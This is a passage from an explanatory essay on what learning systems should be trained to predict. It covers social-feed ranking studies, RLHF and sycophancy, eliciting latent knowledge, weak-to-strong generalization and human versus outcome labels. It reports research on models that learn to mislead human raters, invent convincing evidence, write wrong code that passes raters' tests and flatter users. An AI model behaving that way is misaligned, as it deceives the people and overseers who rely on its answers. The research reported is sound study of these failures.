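*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order, on questions that included whether they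 wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
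| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Users liked its choices slightly better overall, so engagement was some evidence of what they wanted. But among political tweets, the ranking favored ones that users liked less.

The researchers then built each person another feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Giving people what they ask for may therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between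 equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided.

This part of the study was exploratory, and the engagement-based ranking had already chosen about half of the available tweets. A platform with millions of tweets might find polite ones from the other side that users would welcome.

### Experiments and platform changes since 2025

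In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so for these users engagement was a worse guide than chance to which stories they would put first.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 4,965 people used either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. People who switched also became more conservative in their views on policy and current events. They began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, and users kept following such accounts after switching the algorithm off. Even the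 choice of whom to follow, which seems one of the more deliberate choices on a platform, therefore partly reflects earlier recommendations. This also makes the chronological feed a less neutral baseline, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

Other researchers have replaced engagement with a social goal. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable. Together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, so a ranking that is better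 for society may not be the one users enjoy most.

Platforms have begun to ask users more directly. In October 2025, Facebook changed how it recommends Reels, its short videos, and added a "Not Interested" button, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a further change, based on a one-question survey that asked a random sample of users how well a video matched their interests. Users rated only 48.3 percent of the videos that Meta's older rules had classed as a good match as good matches. Meta trained a small model to predict these answers for all users, which raised the figure to 63.2 percent, and added the model's predictions to the ranking score.

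In a test with more than 10 million users, survey ratings and total engagement both rose. High ratings increased by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and engagement increased by 5.2 percent. But a video that matches someone's interests perfectly can still keep them up too late, which the survey did not measure.

### Why platforms still rely on behaviour

Behaviour has advantages over survey answers as evidence of what people value. Every user produces it all the time, and watching a long documentary takes an evening, whereas saying in a survey that you'd like more documentaries takes almost no effort. People answering a survey may also describe the tastes they wish they had.

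Surveys reach far fewer people than click data does, and people who close the app in annoyance are unlikely to answer one. Meta weights survey answers to adjust for this, but it can correct only for differences it can measure. People may also rate their twentieth tweet as carelessly as they scroll, and hasty ratings are a concern for language models trained on human approval too.

A small survey can still show where users' behaviour is a poor guide to what they value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths, and rely less on engagement if satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. Agan and colleagues propose using a small sample of ratings to learn which kinds of post people click on more than they say they want to, then lowering the scores of such posts for everyone.

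Asking for more detail doesn't always help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews drew out preferences that people had not thought to write down, and the participants approved the descriptions based on them. Yet they did not prefer the resulting feeds to a baseline that used fewer details. Most descriptions listed what people wanted without ranking it, so the system had to infer what mattered most. The researchers have since added a step in which users rank their preferences.

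## Language models trained on human approval

A feed learns mostly from what its users do, while a chatbot also learns from what people say about its answers. A chatbot is built on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To turn that program into a helpful assistant, companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to write answers that people rate highly. RLHF is meant to produce correct and useful answers, but it trains the model to win a rater's approval. The two differ whenever an answer looks better to the rater than it is.

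### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method has three steps:

1. Raters read a question with two answers, a and b, and choose the better one.
2. The company trains a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. It fits the scores so that P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance that raters prefer a, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent.
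3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is like the model of the judge, except that it models thousands of raters. Suppose a tenant uploads a 40-page lease and asks whether she can keep a dog. Answer a says yes and sounds confident. Answer b says no and cites clause 31, which does forbid dogs. The raters have a minute each and don't read the lease, and 70 out of 100 choose answer a. The reward model learns to score answer a 0.85 higher than answer b, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. If the raters had read the lease and 95 had chosen answer b, it would have led by 2.94. The lease affects the scores in this formula only through the raters' choices.

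The third step can make matters worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). Here β is the strength of the training. If the language model originally gave the tenant the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, the formula gives:

| Strength of training (β) | Wrong answers |
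|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 95% |

A tool that imitated the raters' choices would favour the wrong answer 70 percent of the time. Strong training pushes that rate higher, because it reinforces whichever answers score highest. Skipping the training and keeping the best-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. With ten attempts at the lease question, at least one answer would be wrong 89 percent of the time, and the reward model would score a wrong answer highest.

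### An early test with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are now far out of date. They trained one small model to answer questions about passages several thousand words long, and another to write short programs. Raters then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

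Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns show how often raters accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
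| Reading, votes on general chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The change occurred because the trained model's answers were harder to fault, not because raters were careless. Raters spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong choice. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the raters wrote.

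The programming reward is a small example of tuning to human choices. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They found that people checking programs mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Passing the benchmark's full set of tests, about 34 per problem, had a correlation of only 0.49 with raters' verdicts, so a team choosing its reward by agreement with people would have picked the two easy tests.

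The size of these effects depends on the raters as well as the models, and Wen and colleagues did not test more or less capable raters. Their raters would probably have caught more of the errors with an hour instead of three minutes.

### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken claim, praising weak work or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, so noticeably sycophantic that the company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

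According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

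Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. The user trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to win more of. This account is OpenAI's early assessment and doesn't come from an experiment that changed one reward at a time, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may have been only part of the cause.

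Later studies found milder forms of the behaviour across the industry. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered the same kinds of requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The community's verdict is also a human judgment based on one side of the story, so some of those writers may have been right. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, which is harder to excuse.

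In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version were about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people trusted the sycophantic versions more and were more inclined to use them again. A company that trained its chatbot on these users' ratings would have made it worse for the other person in each conflict, whose opinion the ratings don't include.

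In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different sets of instructions and tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user argued for a wrong answer.

| Instructions | Correct after the user argued back |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| None | 59.6% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 44.7% |
| Agree, even against the facts | 8.7% |

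All four versions scored between 53 and 55 percent on a general knowledge test without pushback, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave way but not what it could answer. In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. Those who used the accurate version rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the version told always to agree, and were less satisfied than users of any other version.

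These participants were discussing opinions, not the factual questions, so they did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and people may have disliked only the tone. Participants rated the two flattering versions no higher than the model with no special instructions, which suggests that ordinary training had already gained most of the available approval.

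### Is approval the cause?

Human raters prefer agreeable answers less strongly than the usual explanation of sycophancy implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In the first, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a margin of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The margins in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right and agreeing was therefore correct.

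The preference for agreeable answers depended on whom the researchers asked. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, visitors to a public chatbot-ranking site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, raters from five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

Even a weak preference can matter, because training amplifies it. Excluding ties, raters in the first collection chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time. If 59 percent of raters, instead of 70, had preferred the wrong answer about the lease, the strongest training in the table above would still have raised that answer's share from 20 to about 60 percent. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This requires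 a reliable way to recognise when an answer agrees with a false belief.

Language models also show some sycophancy before they are trained on human ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the original text predictor to the finished assistant. When a question included someone's claim about the answer, even the text predictors shifted towards that claim, and they shifted further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They presumably learned this from human writing, where professors are more often right.

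The habit of giving up an answer when the user objects had a different origin. Models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers when a user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version changed its answers more often. Some of those later versions had learned only from example answers and had not yet been trained on comparisons. Training on approval therefore cannot be the whole cause in these models, though it may strengthen the habit.

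### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

Some future tasks may be too complicated for any person to check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose predicted video looks best. A thief, or the system's own plan, might leave a false picture in front of the camera. To predict that picture, the system must contain some information about the tampering, so its owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

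Developers could train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers such questions, on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer these cases correctly. One, the direct translator, puts the system's internal information into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

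| Case | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | "Safe" | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Obvious theft | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft hidden by a false picture | "Safe" | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Only the first two cases can be used for training, because people would label the third wrongly. Both reporters answer those two correctly, so nobody can tell from the training score which one training has produced. If a wrongly labelled case is included by accident, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake. The simulator corresponds to the predicted judge in the New York bail study. Researchers could use court records to find the predicted judge's errors, but nobody has a record of the hidden theft.

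Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating is a more natural solution than simulating, since the system has already worked out what happened, but they count a training method as a failure if they can describe any realistic case in which it would go wrong. In a later contest for solutions, one suggestion was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, which a simulator could otherwise ignore. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a simulator could pass by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

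### Can a strong model outgrow a weak teacher?

Whether real models copy their supervisors' mistakes is partly a matter for experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and the system too complicated to check with a much larger one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new cases, with errors, and trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a large model on correct answers to see how well it could do, and calculated:

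share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the best possible model 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the best model. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60 percent of the time, and so would recover none of the gap.

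The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. These students removed noise, as a model of a judge does, but they had also learned much about the tasks from their earlier training on text, so the labels were needed mainly to identify the task.

The result was much weaker when students predicted which chatbot answer people prefer, as a reward model does. They usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap. This task is the closest to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly for systems far more capable than their raters.

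The students did copy errors, often agreeing with the supervisor in more cases than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right in 60 percent of cases and the student agrees with it in 75 percent, they must share an error in at least 15 percent. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percent of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, that the supervisor's quality limits the student and that too much training on its labels does harm.

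Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent and lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor. The method did not help in every setting, and it would presumably also reinforce the student's confident mistakes.

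Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for human supervisors. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may be able to predict, and therefore copy, human errors much more easily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of their comparison.

### Rewards that a computer can check

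For some tasks, a company can replace the rater with a test. Programs can be run against test cases, and a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a persuasive explanation does not raise the model's score. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

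By late 2026, language models had proved several long-open conjectures in mathematics, and computers had checked some of the proofs step by step. These successes show that a model can be useful even when most people couldn't judge its work by reading it. How much checkable rewards contributed is unclear from these successes, because companies train on many signals at once.

Tests catch only the errors they cover. The two easy tests in the 2024 programming experiment were checkable, but the model learned to write programs that passed them and failed elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues treat such a case as a mistake in specifying the reward, which is easier to fix than a bias in human opinion because an engineer can add the missing tests. Similarly, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must decide whether that statement expresses the original question.

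Many requests to chatbots have no such test. No program can confirm that a message to a grieving friend strikes the right tone or that someone should apologise to her brother. Medical and financial advice may have outcomes, but they often appear only years later. For these requests, companies still rely on human judgment or on another language model's imitation of it.

### Language models as graders

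Human ratings are slow and expensive, so companies increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. They usually validate the grader by comparing its grades with people's, as was done with the Texas exam scorers. This comparison can miss errors that the grader and people share, and it can also go wrong because of how researchers phrase the question.

Suppose a person and a grader both judge that a comment could reasonably be labeled either toxic or harmless. If each has to choose one label, the person may choose "harmless" and the grader "toxic". The comparison then records an error, although their judgments are the same. Another grader that detects nothing offensive answers "harmless" and is scored as correct.

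In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. They let raters select every answer they considered reasonable instead of forcing them to pick one. Graders chosen by the usual method performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with the fuller answers. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, the best grader for toxic comments ranked second from last under forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices generally lack the information needed to reconstruct the fuller answers, so collecting more forced choices doesn't help. It does help to add a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it.

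This makes the comparison with people fairer, but people are still the standard. Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* also found that language models used as graders often gave the same text different scores when asked again.

A grader's preferences matter more when its scores are used as a reward in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement. They then trained a small model with graders that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Emphasising values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can cause sycophancy but does not show that it usually does.

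To measure that effect, the researchers used another grader, which they checked against their own labels. It matched the majority label on 275 of 299 examples, or 92 percent. The 8 percent disagreement rate is larger than the effect the grader measured. Mistakes equally likely in both sets of answers would cancel out, but a tendency to label a warm tone as agreement would not.

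## When human choices are the better target, and how to combine them with outcomes

Copying judges did badly in New York's bail courts because court attendance could show when the judges were wrong. Many decisions can't be checked against a later event, such as whether a comment broke a forum's rules or which food bank should have received a vanload of vegetables. Others have an outcome, but it leaves out something that experienced staff notice. In both cases, human choices can be the better target, depending largely on which choices the builder collects and how.

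### Whether someone broke a rule

A tool designer who distrusts people's judgments about whether a rule was broken might ask them only for facts and let software apply the rule. For example, if a block of flats bans aggressive dogs, people would say whether the dog in each photo looks aggressive, and the software would count every "yes" as a violation.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this approach with invented rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Each rule banned three features and came with 2,000 images or short texts. For each item, 20 people who had not seen the rule said which features were present. Another 20 read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

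The descriptions implied more violations than people found when they judged directly whether the rule was broken. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Part of the gap could come from small errors adding up, since someone who wrongly ticks each of three features 10 percent of the time will turn 27 percent of harmless items into violations. But people also reported 11 of the 12 features more often when they were only describing, so these errors can't explain the whole gap. Telling them about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close it.

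Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. Calling a dog aggressive in a survey harms nobody, but ruling that its owner broke the rules might harm the owner. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

Models trained on the two sets of answers differed in the same way. Those trained on descriptions were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts and predicted more violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell as much as it did when 20 to 40 percent of the training labels were corrupted, or when 50 to 95 percent of the data was discarded. For online comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by about 2 percent, while training the smaller model on verdicts improved it by about 5.5 percent. Results for comments varied a lot between runs, however.

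Accuracy here means agreement with people, which was a poor measure for bail. It is more reasonable for a house rule about dogs, because the rule has little meaning beyond how fair-minded people would apply it. The people giving the verdicts must still be suitable and work in good conditions. Here they were paid online workers, and tenants or landlords might apply the rule differently. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new verdicts in conditions that limit bias, which costs more than reusing an organisation's old decisions.

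The experiments are better evidence about how to enforce rules, such as a dress code, than about how to predict crime. Zewe's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, an MIT News article, suggests that a model trained on descriptions could overestimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, leading to higher bail. But reoffending is a future event, and forecasts of it can be checked against records, though the records are imperfect.

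### Who should come first

Later events also can't settle questions of priority. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and sends volunteers to deliver it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Delivering to a nearby pantry saves the driver time, but a pantry across the city may serve poorer people. Delivery records can't show how much farther a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

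Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building a tool from the views of the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. It worked in four steps:

1. Each participant chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in features such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. A linear model learned that person's weights.
2. Most participants also wrote their own points system, compared it with the learned model and kept whichever represented their views better.
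3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients.
4. The software combined the rankings with the Borda rule. With three recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0.

If one model ranks the recipients A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, B wins with 3 points, against 2 for A and 1 for C. Participants wanted the groups to have unequal voting power, on average giving staff 46 percent, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent.

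Lee and colleagues ran the finished tool on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the charity's dispatchers.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
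| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The dispatchers had not planned such an uneven distribution. They were busy and tended to choose places they remembered from recent deliveries. A tool trained on their past decisions would have learned the same habit, whereas the one trained on the participants' considered choices produced a fairer distribution and slightly shorter trips, even though both could be described as "trained on human choices".

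Even carefully considered choices depend on how researchers ask for them. One staff member put travel time first when she compared pairs of options, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote her own rules. A learned model predicted 90 percent of the new choices made by the director of a shelter and food pantry, while his own points system predicted only 76 percent. He still chose the points system, because he thought a policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case answers.

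The people who eat the food had no vote, and Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers also drew up the list of features, using earlier interviews. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of 80 research papers on "participatory AI", found that most projects likewise consulted people about particular settings and left the main design decisions to others.

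### When experts know something the outcome omits

Child protection has outcomes, but the usual one is narrow. A family may need help urgently without any prospect of the court-ordered removal that the Allegheny tool predicts. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from the screeners in cases where they nearly always agree, and from outcomes elsewhere. Each call has only one screener, so their agreement has to be estimated:

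1. Train a model to predict the screener's decision from the recorded facts.
2. Find the calls where the model is at least 95 percent sure of the decision. If its probabilities are accurate, screeners really did decide that way about 95 percent of the time.
3. Check that the prediction doesn't rest on one person. A screener who works every Saturday night might handle nearly all calls of a certain kind. The method calculates how each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more, and drops cases where a few people drive the result or where screeners pull it in opposite directions.
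4. Use the screener's decision as the label for the remaining consistent cases, and the recorded outcome for all others.
5. Train the final tool on the combined labels.

Suppose screeners investigate 97 of 100 calls about one kind of home, and 10 of those investigations lead to a removal. They investigate 60 of 100 calls about another kind, and 15 of those investigations lead to a removal. A tool trained on removals gives the two kinds scores of about 10 and 25 percent. With combined labels, the first kind scores close to 100 percent and moves above the second. The new ranking is better if those families needed help short of removal, but worse if screeners were mistaking poverty for neglect.

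De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that combined labels are at least as close to the construct overall as outcomes alone if, among the consistent cases, the experts' decisions match the construct at least as often as the outcomes do. An agency can't check this condition from its records, because the construct isn't in them.

They therefore tested the method on simulated decisions about emergency patients, where they could define the right answer. Patients needed priority if they would be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or were in severe pain, but the recorded outcome covered only admission. The table shows how often each model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't.

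| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Decisions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, but guess about younger, pain-free patients who need admission | 80% | 54% | 86% |
| Half of them turn down every woman | 80% | 67% | 82% |
| All turn down 80% of women who need priority | 80% | 61% | 81% |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all down | 80% | 62% | 80% |
| All turn down every woman | 80% | 54% | 60% |

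In the top row, copying the experts was barely better than chance, but their decisions were still useful once the method separated what they knew from what they guessed. The method also worked despite considerable prejudice, as long as the experts applied it inconsistently. When they all followed the same absolute rule, the method wrongly classified the rule as expertise.

One warning sign is a large change in how often the tool selects each group. In the last row, combining the labels shifted the gap between women's and men's selection rates by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased cases. An agency can calculate this change without knowing the right answers, but a large change may also mean the new labels corrected an old error.

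De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the models on 46,544 real calls to Allegheny County from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a tool. They checked how often each model's highest-scoring investigated calls led to a removal, an allegation confirmed by the caseworker, or an offer of services to the family. None of the models had been trained on the last two. The model trained on removals was good at finding removals but poor at finding the other two. The model trained on screeners' decisions had the opposite strengths. The combined model did about as well as the removal model on removals, and found considerably more confirmed allegations and families offered services.

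This is evidence that screeners notice needs that removals don't measure. But caseworkers decide whether to confirm an allegation or offer services, and they may share the screeners' beliefs, which weakens the evidence. Hospital records would have been a more independent check.

### Choosing a target for a tutoring scheme

Guerdan and colleagues, in *Ground(less) Truth*, divide building a tool into measurement and prediction. In the measurement step, the builder chooses a recorded quantity to stand for the construct. In the prediction step, software learns to forecast that quantity. Testing the tool on new cases checks only the prediction step, so a tool can pass with a badly chosen target. The problem is easy to overlook. Guerdan and colleagues found that 66 of 72 experiments on people working with predictive tools treated the recorded target as the real one, gave people and software the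 same facts, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes.

Their framework uses a diagram of the quantities in a decision, with an arrow wherever one affects another. Suppose a school wants a tool to help choose pupils for maths tutoring. The school's files contain pupils' marks (X), teachers' past choices of whom to tutor (D) and final exam results (Y). Teachers also know things that are not in the files (Z), such as a parent's illness. The construct (Y*) is whether a pupil would fall behind without a tutor. The arrows show five possible problems with using the exam result as a target.

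| Problem | Arrows | In the school's records |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Y* → Y | A pupil may pass with little understanding, or fail because of a fever |
| Intervention effects | D → Y | Tutored pupils pass more often because they had a tutor |
| Selective labels | D → Y | Nobody knows how a tutored pupil would have done alone |
| Selection bias | X → D | Few pupils with very low marks went without a tutor |
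| Confounding | Z → D and Z → Y | Trouble at home affects both the teacher's choice and the exam |

Suppose that 100 past pupils had very low marks, and half of them would have failed without a tutor. Teachers chose 80 for tutoring, which cut the number of failures among them from 40 to 8. Ten of the other 20 failed. Another 100 pupils had slightly low marks and no tutoring, and 25 failed. A tool trained on all these results would estimate a risk of 18 percent for very low marks and 25 percent for slightly low marks, so it would send the tutors to the wrong group.

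Training only on untutored pupils fixes this, because 10 failures out of 20 gives the correct 50 percent. But it works only if those 20 were like the other 80. If teachers had picked the pupils with trouble at home for tutoring, perhaps only 4 of the remaining 20 would have failed. The estimate would then drop to 20 percent, and the order would be wrong again.

Teachers' choices would put the two groups in the right order, since teachers tutored 80 percent of one and none of the other. But a tool tuned to match those choices would also reproduce any mistaken belief teachers share, such as that quiet pupils are coping. The school's best starting point is probably the exam results of untutored pupils, compared with teachers' choices to see where the two conflict. For any kind of pupil whom teachers almost always tutored, there are hardly any untutored results, so the teachers' choice is the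 better label unless the school has reason to think the teachers were wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier research on the Allegheny tool. The builder imagines a tool that predicts its target perfectly and asks what would still be worrying. Even with a perfect forecast of exam failure, a school would still have to decide whether to give a tutoring place to the pupil most likely to fail or to the one a tutor would help most. It could set that priority much as the food charity did, by asking the people affected.

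### Reporting several targets side by side

The easiest way to combine them is to train a tool on one target and test it against several others, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with services and confirmed allegations. The school could check whether pupils with high risk scores also got poor marks the following year and whether their teachers were worried about them. If the tool predicts exam failure well but not poor marks or teachers' concerns, the exam results may reflect something specific to the exam, such as nerves.

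Checking a tool against several targets exposes errors specific to one target but not errors common to all of them, so a measure recorded by outsiders is more useful than another one from the same staff. The check takes little computing, but collecting further outcomes takes time. Somebody also has to decide what to do when the targets disagree, and a single combined score would hide that decision in its weights.

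### Following a random sample

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, proves that records of students' characteristics, advisers' actions and later results can never show by themselves whether advisers are targeting their help expertly. Suppose advisers meet 100 of 200 students with identical files, and 80 of those they meet graduate, compared with 60 of the rest. The advisers may have spotted students whom a meeting would help, or the meetings may be useless and the advisers may have met students who were going to graduate anyway. The records would be identical in both cases. Choosing at random which students to meet can separate these explanations. The study recommends asking advisers how they choose, which could at least reveal what they look for.

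A lottery would show whether the meetings help. The school could draw lots for some of the tutoring places among pupils with similar marks, then compare the winners' results with the losers'. Because chance decides who gets a tutor, trouble at home should be about equally common in both groups. An agency that dismisses most calls could investigate a random sample of those it would otherwise dismiss to find out what its staff miss.

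Random selection gives some people a decision that nobody would have chosen for them. This does fairly little harm at the school, where there are too few tutors anyway. But a random home visit intrudes on a family, and releasing a random sample of defendants might endanger someone. Small samples are also imprecise. If 18 percent of 200 randomly chosen cases turn out badly, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, and it takes more than 1,400 cases to bring it below 2.

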